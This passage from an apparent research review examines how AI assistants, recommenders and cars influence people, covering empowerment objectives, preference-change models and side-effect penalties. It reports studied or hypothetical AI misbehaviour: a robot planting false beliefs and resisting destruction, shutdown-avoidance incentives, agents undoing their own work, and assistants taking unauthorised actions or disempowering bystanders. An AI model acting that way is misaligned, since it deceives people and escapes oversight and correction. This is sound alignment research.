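Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure for artificial agents with no task of their own. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) explains that it was meant to unify drives as different as saving money, leading a gang and staying healthy. An assistant applies the measure to someone else rather than to itself. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) traces that step to Salge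 and Polani's 2017 proposal to replace Asimov's laws of robotics by having a robot keep a human's empowerment high.

### Counting options in bits

Suppose the driver behind the gap in the merge example can hold speed, accelerate, brake or change lanes, and each choice leads to a recognisably different situation a few seconds later. With four possible outcomes, the driver's choice carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. If the car merges, only braking and changing lanes avoid a crash, which leaves two safe outcomes, or 1 bit.

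Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", give the general formula:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

Here s is the current situation, A is the person's sequence of actions, S′ is the situation afterwards, and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that the probing car used. The formula takes the uncertainty about S′ before the actions are known and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once they are known. It then takes the maximum of this difference over every way of assigning probabilities to the available actions, whether or not the person would ever act that way.

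Options that make no difference don't increase a person's empowerment. In Du and colleagues' example, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two.

Randomness also lowers empowerment. If a driver has two options and each leads to the other's outcome 10% of the time, the driver's empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53. A car that behaves at random reduces the empowerment of the drivers around it in the same way. Rewarding a planner for those drivers' empowerment therefore encourages predictable behavior, unlike the long-term planners described earlier, which kept drivers in doubt.

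### Clearing a path to an unknown goal

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where blocks trap a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal. Only the assistant can move the blocks, and it doesn't know the goal. It estimates empowerment by sampling 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The researchers compared it with an assistant that uses the person's movements to infer the goal from a list of candidates. The table shows the results of 100 trials per method, with the person trapped in the centre.

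| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so the block stayed there. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem, but people took longer to reach the goal with its help. When the person started in a corner, goal inference succeeded at least 90% of the time.

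Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's commands, but it couldn't see the flags. It earned a reward for successful landings, and one version also earned a small bonus for empowerment. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the software simulated 10 random continuations from each state and measured how much the final positions varied. With the bonus, the copilot learned to steady the craft, and people landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% without it (p < 0.0001).

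Random continuations give a poor estimate in more complicated settings. Myers, Ellis and colleagues replaced them with learned predictions in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). One prediction of the future takes the person's current action into account and the other doesn't. The assistant's reward is

r = log [P(later state | current state, person's action) / P(later state | current state)]

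With logarithms to base 2, the assistant's reward is 2 bits if the person's action made what followed four times as likely. The average of this reward over what the person actually does is the *effective empowerment*. It can be much lower than the maximum in Du's formula, because people don't use all their options equally.

On the grid with two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than Du's but eventually did about as well. On harder grids, with up to 10 blocks, Du's method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers also used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation. The table gives average scores.

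| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Infers the cook's reward | Du's method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one case, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead, though this may have been slower. The assistant that inferred the cook's reward never did much better than random behavior, and in one kitchen it did far worse. The results are therefore weak evidence about how empowerment compares with goal inference that works well. The tests also didn't involve real people.

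Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

E is effective empowerment added up over time, β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions, e is the constant 2.718..., and J is the person's average reward. High empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that every state is reachable, and that the person is equally likely to have any goal. The guarantee applies to the average over all possible goals, so a person with a particular goal may still do badly.

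### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied effective empowerment to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. When the next words are easy to predict, typing them gives the programmer almost no control over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write them and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

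To make training examples, the software cuts an existing program at a random point and has a language model estimate how probable each of the following words was. The software keeps the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The combined probability is 0.85 after three words and 0.42 after four, so the example ends after the third.

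An assistant trained this way helped another language model, which played the programmer, solve 17.6% of 554 competition problems, compared with 7.0% for the best alternative. When 18 people tried both the trained assistant and an untrained version limited to short suggestions, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained one more (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the untrained version, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

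The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, and the untrained one made 333. People accepted roughly 17 from the trained assistant and 21 from the untrained one. They may have preferred the trained assistant mainly because it interrupted them less. The threshold in this study was much looser, at about 6%, so the assistant learned to write more than the obvious.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that unpredictability gives only an upper limit on empowerment. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. The assistant would still stop and let the programmer choose the name.

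### Whether the machine gains by changing people

A recommender that maximises engagement scores higher when its users acquire tastes that are easier to satisfy. Suppose a recommender instead maximises its users' empowerment and offers the documentary fan from the earlier example four different programmes. The fan has 2 bits of choice both before and after coming to like quiz clips, so changing the fan's tastes doesn't increase the recommender's reward. Putting a documentary first doesn't increase it either, because the fan still has the same four options.

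This argument holds for the maximum in Du's formula, which ignores what people actually choose, but not for effective empowerment. After the merge, a driver who is equally likely to brake or change lanes has 1 bit of effective empowerment. A driver who has the same options but brakes 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. A machine rewarded for effective empowerment would gain by making the second driver less predictable, even if nothing on the road changed. Myers and colleagues did not test for this.

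Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, warn that a robot with their objective might give people false beliefs about one another, because more people may get what they want if everybody wrongly expects everybody else to cooperate. They suggest penalizing the robot when people's beliefs about others' behavior differ from its own predictions. They also expect the robot to usually let people pause it, but to stop them from destroying it if it believes it is useful to them.

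The machine still needs a model of what the person can do and what each action would lead to, even though it doesn't have to guess the person's goal. If the car's software hasn't detected a motorcycle beside the driver, it will calculate that a merge leaves the driver two safe options when there is only one. Heitzig and Potham's robot needs more than this, because it has to predict how people would behave for every goal they might have.

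### Options that nobody wants

In information theory, a crash counts as an outcome like any other, so the driver has three outcomes after the merge, or 1.58 bits instead of 1. Looking further ahead reduces the error, because a crash ends the driver's choices. Suppose the driver makes two decisions in a row, each normally with four options. Without the merge, there are 16 possible outcomes, or 4 bits. With it, the two safe first choices lead to four outcomes each and the crash to one, for a total of nine, or 3.17 bits. The crash now adds only 0.17 bits to the 3 bits from safe outcomes.

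People also give up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues mention a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options would discourage them from having the child. The game Lunar Lander has a simpler version of the problem, because a spacecraft that has landed can't go anywhere else. When Du and colleagues made the empowerment bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and kept the spacecraft hovering.

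Having too many options can be a burden as well. Heitzig and Potham therefore count goals that a person would actually manage to reach:

power = log₂ Σ C²

C is the probability of reaching a goal, discounted for delay, and the sum covers every goal the person might have. The exponent can be any number above 1, but they favour 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of the four goals they pick, which gives 0 bits.

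In their model of imperfect choice, a person might get the item they want 60% of the time when picking from six, but only 28% of the time when picking from 20. By their measure, the person has 1.09 bits of power with six items and 0.65 with 20, so the robot would offer the shorter menu. The original measure always favours the longer menu. Unlike the original, their measure requires a list of possible goals, and whoever writes the list influences what counts as power.

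In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of the objective on a small grid where a locked door blocked a simulated person. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The grid contained only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the objective divides power between people.

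### Helping one person at another's expense

Researchers can also apply the same mathematics to the machine's own empowerment instead of the person's. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), Ji, Lin and colleagues trained agents to increase their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game, and one of them built a house. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner use a language-model agent's own empowerment to estimate how capable it is. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create a power-seeking agent.

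An assistant that empowers one person may disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant and with one that acted at random. Each row of the table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment across 100 random layouts.

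| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any loss of empowerment, however small. If the experiments followed it, an assistant that raised or lowered the bystander's empowerment by chance would score about 50%. Only the 96% result is far above that. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal. The other assistant had less reason to do this, because its estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

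The choice of baseline also affects what counts as a loss. In some layouts, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant never moved the box, because freeing the bystander didn't help the user. The study counts this as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident. Compared with having no assistant at all, the bystander would have lost nothing. In other layouts, the assistant did cause the harm, for example by standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run.

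The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. In a separate set of 110 layouts, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective left the bystander more empowered in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly (p < 0.001).

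If the machine simply added up everyone's options, one person's large gain could make up for another's loss of all choice. Heitzig and Potham's objective limits such trades. In its simplest version, each person adds 1/k to a total, where k is the number of goals they can reach with certainty, and the machine tries to keep that total low. Reducing someone's options from two to one adds 1/2 to the total. Giving more options to another person who already has at least two lowers it by less than 1/2, so that person's gain can't justify taking away someone else's last choice.

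### Drivers competing for the same space

Nobody appears to have tested a car that is rewarded for other drivers' empowerment, either on a road or with people in a driving simulator. In the closest experiment, *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020), a mobile robot was rewarded for the empowerment of the pedestrians around it. The robot reduced their travel time, and participants in an interactive study considered it more social than robots using other leading methods.

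*Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) applies empowerment to cars, but each car maximises its own, in order to ease congestion. A car stuck close behind another has low empowerment because all its actions lead to similar outcomes. In the merge example, this objective could encourage the car to take the gap, because that would give it more room.

A car rewarded only for the other driver's empowerment would never merge, and would score even higher by staying off the road, so it also needs an objective of its own. If the designer subtracts c points for each bit of empowerment the driver loses, merging is worth 105p − 100 − c points, because the driver goes from 2 bits to 1. At c = 3, the car merges only if the probability of braking is above 0.981, almost the same threshold as for the courteous car with a weight of 1. At c = 5 or more, it never merges.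 Instead of estimating how much the driver dislikes braking, the designer must decide how many points a bit is worth. The penalty is also the same for a driver towing a heavy trailer as for one who hardly minds slowing down.

The people in the merging car have options too. Suppose they have two while stuck behind the truck and would have four after merging, but the merge would cut the driver behind from four to two. The total number of bits stays the same, and so does Heitzig and Potham's total, which is 1/2 + 1/4 before and after, so neither objective favours merging or waiting. If the driver behind starts with only two options and the merge leaves one, the total number of bits still doesn't change, but Heitzig and Potham's total rises from 1 to 1.25, so the car waits.

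On a busy road, a car that plans around one human driver at a time, as Lazar and colleagues' cars do to increase road capacity, would miss much of its effect on empowerment, because a driver who brakes or changes lanes takes options away from others. Yang and colleagues see a similar difficulty in adding more bystanders to their objective, since the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

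## Does steering an action differ from changing a preference?

A merging car that gets a driver to brake and a recommender that gets a documentary fan to like quiz clips both have an influence incentive, but the car changes what the driver does, while the recommender changes what the fan likes.

| System | What changes | How long it lasts | Does the person notice? | Is it reversible? | Whose standards judge it? |
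|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging car | Speed or lane | Seconds | Yes, though perhaps not that the car planned it | Yes, unless there is a crash | The driver's, which stay the same |
| Car that meets the same driver repeatedly | Expectations of the car | Dozens of meetings | Partly | Probably, through new experience | The driver's, which mostly stay the same |
| Robot that unbalanced the pendulum | Belief about the robot's goal | Perhaps until somebody corrects it | Apparently not | Probably, by telling the person | The person's, which stay the same |
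| Flattering assistant | View of a conflict, trust in the assistant | Unknown beyond one conversation | Often not | Unknown | The person's, which may have changed |
| Recommender that shifts tastes | What the user likes | Possibly years | Possibly not | Uncertain | The old tastes or the new ones |

A false belief can also last for years without the person suspecting it, so neither duration nor secrecy is unique to changed preferences. The last column gives the best reason to think that changing a preference differs in kind, because the documentary fan judges the change by the new tastes and approves of it.

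### A standard that can move

Carroll and colleagues make this difference exact in their 2024 paper. Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds a set of cognitive states, written θ, each with its own reward function R_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

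T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

An action a in state s can therefore change both the world, to s′, and the standard by which the person judges it, to θ′. If one plan is best by every θ the person could reach, the designer can choose it. Otherwise, the problem is "normatively ambiguous".

In the merge example, the cars' positions and speeds change, but the driver's θ does not. The driver may lose 3 points by braking, but would value that loss the same way before and after the merge, so the conflict is between the driver and the car. A taste shift creates a conflict between two versions of one person, and a designer who counts that person's interests in full must still decide which version's preferences to use.

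Suppose a system can leave a user alone for three periods or shift the user's preferences in the first.

| Plan and judge | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Shift, judged at the time | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shift, judged by the original preferences | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

A designer who adds up the user's ratings as they come in will change the user's preferences, because that scores 4 points and leaving them alone scores 3. If the designer scores both options by the user's original preferences, leaving them alone still scores 3 but changing them scores −2, so the designer won't change them. More data about the user wouldn't settle which method to use, because both methods give correct totals.

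As with the quiz clips, the system gains from the shift only if it plans far enough ahead, which here means three periods. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for finite problems without randomness, in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the original one. If the long-run average rating after the shift is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises ratings given at the time will shift the person once its horizon is long enough.

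### Eight ways to pick the judge

The paper compares eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose standards they apply. To apply them to the example, suppose the shifted user would rate each period of the shift at 2, even the first, and each undisturbed period at 0. Suppose also the user's preferences would have stayed the same without the system. The last column shows how many of the paper's five small examples have a best plan that changes the person.

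| Notion | Who judges | Choice in the three-period example | Changes the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Shift, 4 to 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Shift, 6 to 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone, 3 to −2 | 3 of 5 |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave alone, 3 to −2 | 3 of 5 |
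| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Leave alone | 0 of 5 |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the current step only | Leave alone, 1 to 0 | 3 of 5 |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the designer selects | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | Leave alone | 1 of 5 |

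UD stands for "unambiguously desirable". A plan is UD if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no system. ParetoUD picks a UD plan for which no other UD plan is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

If a person's standards never change, seven of the eight notions lead to the same plans. Only the myopic notion can differ, because it ignores later steps. The choice of which standards to judge a plan by matters once those standards can change. This is the strongest formal support for treating preference change as a separate kind of influence.

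Judging by the original preferences sounds like a way to stop a system from changing anyone, but it isn't. In one of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. Initial reward tells the assistant to push him into poetry and keep him there, because the man he used to be wanted it. Natural shifts reward and myopic reward do the same. (The safe shifts used to penalize recommenders have this weakness too, since they also judge by the preferences a person had or would have had.)

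The two notions that prevent most unwanted influence also prevent most other action. A system that follows constrained real-time reward does nothing in all five examples. A system that follows ParetoUD acts in one of them. It can also act for someone stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, because their present self and both future selves agree that staying stuck is worst. Such agreement may be rare, and a tutor or therapy chatbot that could never change what people want would lose much of its purpose.

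A designer also can't tell from the rewards and dynamics alone whether to judge a system's influence by the person's preferences before or after it. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would hate now and welcome afterwards, and a fitness app that can nudge tired Diana off the couch, which she resents until she has exercised. The two problems have the same rewards and dynamics, but most people would want the app to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone.

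Something other than the rewards must explain the difference, possibly how the change comes about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* holds that some value changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or hold back legitimate ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for people whose moral judgements change between sessions. A later answer deserves more weight if it reflects a better-formed preference, and less if the person had stopped considering all the information.

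### Choosing for a later self

Governments face a version of this problem when they nudge people, which means changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people would be glad of it afterwards, "as judged by themselves", with full information and time to reflect. Listing healthy dishes first in a cafeteria passes this test because the diners already wanted to be healthy, and the nudge changes only how they pursue that goal.

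The test has problems when a nudge changes what a person wants. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a government that nudges a contentedly child-free person into adopting. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test, even though the person didn't want it beforehand. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that the test may give no single answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy with either choice.

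Pettigrew has a counterexample to the idea that asking people both before and after fixes this. Someone values a child-free life at 120 and parenthood at 128. After adopting, they would value the child-free life at 8 and parenthood at 12. They prefer parenthood at both times, yet adopting takes them from a life they value at 120 to one they value at 12. Pettigrew thinks they would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret.

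His alternative treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and takes a weighted average of how each self values a whole life. If the present self gets three times the weight of the future one, parenthood in this case scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. The child-free life scores 120, so the government shouldn't nudge. Suppose instead that the person values the child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. Parenthood then averages 38 against 12 for the child-free life, and the nudge can be legitimate even though the person currently prefers the child-free life.

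With the same weights, the three-period shift scores ¾ × (−2) + ¼ × 6 = 0, against 3 for leaving the user alone. If each period's self counts equally, the shifted user gets two-thirds of the weight, and the shift scores higher, 3.33 to 3. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting these weights, and a nudger has to find out which weights the user has chosen. Carroll and colleagues add that someone who reassesses the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

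The two papers also disagree about whether a planner may overrule a person whose selves all agree. ParetoUD would allow the nudge into unhappy parenthood, since both versions of the person prefer parenthood. Pettigrew would forbid it. Carroll and colleagues side with the unanimous selves in an example of their own, where the original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but over three periods real-time reward totals 45 if the planner influences the person in the first two and 15 if it never does, because the changed self rates both options higher.

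The dispute depends on whether points from different selves measure the same thing. If they do, a fall from 120 to 12 is a disaster that unanimity shouldn't excuse. If they don't, the 45 points are meaningless, and so is the 4 to 3 result in the three-period example. That result would reverse if each of the shifted user's points were worth less than three quarters of an original point. Neither assumption is safe to build into software that learns its numbers from clicks.

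### Preferences about preferences

People also have views about what they would like to want. A man may enjoy quiz clips every evening and wish he didn't. In *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) gives an extreme case. Someone injects you with a drug that makes you strongly desire another dose every morning, and supplies the doses for life. Neither the drug nor the desire is pleasant. If fulfilled desires add up, your life has improved enormously, which almost nobody would accept. One reply is to count only global desires, which are about one's life as a whole. Most people's global desires would reject the addiction, however many daily desires it fulfills.

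A DR-MDP represents such views only indirectly, through how R_θ scores the system's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions also score the change from one θ to another. In the three-period example, a penalty of more than 1 point for an unwanted shift would be enough to stop a system that maximizes real-time reward from causing it. The user could also give a positive score to a wanted change, as a smoker might when asking for help to stop craving cigarettes.

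A system that can change what people like might also change what they wish they liked, so users could come to approve of the change. A third layer of preferences, used to judge the second, could be changed in the same way. Carroll and colleagues report a reply by the economist George, who argued in 2001 that most changes affect only first-order preferences. In those cases, people can still use their higher-order preferences to judge the change. That seems plausible for snacks and video clips, but much less so for a political conversion, after which people often approve of both their new views and how they came to hold them.

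A person's earlier self isn't always the better judge of a change in preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, that change people's core preferences and teach them something they couldn't have learned otherwise. Similarly, a user who has never watched a documentary doesn't know what a fan of them knows. But an addict has also learned what craving is like, so new knowledge alone doesn't make a change legitimate.

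### How steering actions adds up

The opposing view is that steering an action and changing a preference differ only in degree, because people form preferences partly by acting. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected one less. They also describe preferences as layered, from passing urges through goals and commitments to lasting values, which leaves no obvious point where influence on behavior ends and influence on preferences begins.

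Steering an action can also change a preference, as Carroll and colleagues show in a thought experiment set in the kitchen game Overcooked. A cook's liking for handling onions runs from 0 to 1, and each onion the cook delivers moves it halfway to 1. A robot blocks the plates, so a cook whose liking starts at 0 delivers an onion instead. That raises the liking to 0.5, and two more onions raise it to 0.875. A soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a cook who likes onions collects more reward, and a robot that maximises real-time reward can gain more by continuing to block the plates. Drivers who meet the same car repeatedly also learn from each encounter, though the driving experiments measured their behavior and not their preferences.

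The boundary between steering an action and changing a preference is also hard to find in practice. Behavior often doesn't show whether a person's beliefs or tastes produced it, and current methods of learning rewards pick up both, along with passing states such as hunger. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change in the person's reward function.

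Even when preferences change gradually, the user's ranking of the plans can flip at a particular point. Suppose the user in the three-period example has moved 30% of the way to the new preferences, and scores each plan 30% of the way between the two sets of totals. The shift then scores 0.4 and leaving alone scores 2.1, so this user still agrees with the original one. At 50%, the shift wins by 2 to 1.5. The ranking flips at about 45%, and the designer has to choose between the original and changed preferences only past that point. Most single acts of steering probably change preferences by much less than that. The evidence that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that choices change preferences mainly when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with, so steering is more likely to change the preferences of a driver with no view about lanes than those of one who has always hated the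 slow lane.

Steering an action and changing a preference therefore lie on one scale, but they still differ. Designers can judge a single nudge by the person's current standards, but they also need to monitor how repeated nudges affect those standards.

### A crash needs no change of taste

Changing a preference is not necessarily worse than prompting an action. In the merge example, a car that merges whenever the other driver is 98% likely to brake will crash in two of every 100 merges, although the decision takes a second and does not change the driver's values. A documentary fan who comes to prefer quiz clips has lost little by comparison, even judged by their original tastes, and may change back.

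There is also no puzzle about whose standards to use in judging a crash, because a driver would consider it terrible both beforehand and after being injured, and a driver who dies has no later preferences to consult. How hard a change is to judge doesn't determine how much harm it does. A designer who ranked every preference change above every prompted action would therefore worry more about changing someone's taste for quiz clips than about causing a collision.

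A chatbot can also do lasting damage by steering a single action. The Claude users who regretted sending messages it had drafted could see the mistake because their standards hadn't changed, but they had already sent the messages.

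## Which remedies work in more than one setting

Engineers designed the courtesy term for cars and the shift penalty for recommenders. The table shows how these remedies, along with restricted human models and empowerment, work in other settings.

| Remedy | Merging car | Recommender | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for cost against a baseline | Works while the car can predict the driver's loss | Fades as the user's tastes change | Misses harm that the user comes to approve of |
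| Penalize any change | Discourages opening a gap for a driver | Limits taste shifts, including good ones | Discourages teaching and therapy |
| Restrict the human model | Avoids relying on the driver, but can leave the car stuck | Removes the reward for shifting tastes, but not every shift | May have no separate human model to restrict |
| Reward empowerment | Needs a second objective before the car will merge | Protects the number of choices, not their quality | Suits routine work better than requests for advice |

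### What to compare the system with

The first two remedies need a baseline by definition. A restricted human model also needs a baseline, which is a default action, and Yang and colleagues needed one to measure how much empowerment a bystander lost.

Researchers have studied this choice in a simpler setting, with robots that cause side effects such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's task reward at each step:

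reward − β · d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world is from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The paper compares three baselines:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the system began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing since then.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the system had done nothing instead of its last action.

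In one simulated test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three distance measures led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. The agent could have reached its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. A recommender with this baseline could gain by hiding quiz clips from a documentary fan who was starting to like them because of a friend.

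The inaction baseline avoids this, since the customer eats the sushi whether or not the agent acts. But it can make an agent undo its own work. In another test, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so a safe vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If each of those steps costs 1 point and 18 steps remain, the agent earns 32 points by leaving the vase safe and 48 by putting it back so that it breaks two steps later. In the experiments, every penalty that also counted reversible changes led the agent to put the vase back at least some of the time.

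An assistant could have the same incentive. If it helps someone quit smoking who would otherwise have continued, every later month without cigarettes counts as a deviation from the baseline, and a relapse would end the penalty.

Stepwise inaction penalizes each action only once, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. This avoided both problems in Krakovna and colleagues' tests, but it also removes the reward for undoing harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty.

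*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect the intended results. In the belt example, rewarding the system for every moment the vase is intact would remove the incentive to put it back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that rewards that continue after the task is done give a system a reason to avoid being shut down, and they consider the problem unsolved.

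Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, a car that stops acting at any moment will crash, so a car compared with that baseline gets no penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee. A courtesy term with this baseline would have the same flaw. If the driver alongside would lose 100 points when the car released its steering wheel, the car would get no penalty for forcing that driver to brake and lose 3. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the researchers say such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

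Recent work still uses different baselines. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) penalizes changes from the starting state, but only in features the system isn't supposed to control. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) draws the line between benefit and harm at the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. A saved vase counts as a benefit, so this baseline gives the agent no reason to break it, but the designer needs a measure of value, not just of difference.

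*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead tests whether AI assistants do only what the user authorised. In 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, 11 language models took unauthorised actions, such as contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% in the other kinds of task. Permission is therefore a less reliable guide when the user's wishes are unclear. A log of emails and calendar changes also wouldn't show whether the assistant had changed what the user wanted.

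Two definitions of harm require someone to choose a baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) uses a default action or policy, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility. For example, an assistant that ignores a user's description of a dangerous mole has harmed the user if the baseline is an honest answer, but not if the baseline is silence.

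### Charging for cost

A courtesy term blocks little useful influence, because it doesn't penalize the car for leaving a driver better off. But the designer has to know what the driver loses, and Sun and colleagues assume that the car has access to the driver's cost function. An outsider with a camera could check how hard other drivers brake, but couldn't tell from that how much the braking bothers them.

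The courtesy penalty can shrink as people get used to the system. Suppose the driver in the merge example comes to expect the car to push in and eases off early, so that the driver loses 1 point by braking instead of 3. With a courtesy weight of 1, the car now merges when the probability of braking is above 0.962, down from 0.980. A planner that looked many encounters ahead could gain by getting drivers used to giving way.

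In a recommender, the penalty for the person's losses can disappear once their tastes change. Suppose the documentary fan's enjoyment matches the engagement scores used earlier. In each of the first 10 sessions of quiz clips, the fan loses 2 points of enjoyment, and the recommender is penalized by that amount on top of the 2 points of engagement it gives up. After that, the fan likes clips, so there is no further loss by the fan's current tastes. The recommender comes out ahead after 24 sessions instead of 17, so the penalty only delays the shift. Measuring losses by the fan's original tastes would prevent the shift if those losses had a weight above 1.5, but it would also discourage changes that the fan would welcome.

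Finding the right weight by trial and error can fail too. Lindner and colleagues describe designers who start with a high weight and lower it until the system does what they want. Suppose the other driver brakes with probability 0.98 and the designer lowers the courtesy weight one point at a time. At weights of 2 and 1, the car still waits. At 0 it merges, but the other driver's loss no longer counts. The designer has skipped the weights between 0 and 1 at which the car would merge and still count that loss.

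### Penalizing change

A penalty on change doesn't require an estimate of what people lose, but the size of a change doesn't show whether it is harmful. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each unit of waste, so it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one whose waste is a larger amount of oxygen. Similarly, a recommender penalized for each unit of taste change would receive a smaller penalty for a small shift towards gambling videos than for a larger one towards cookery.

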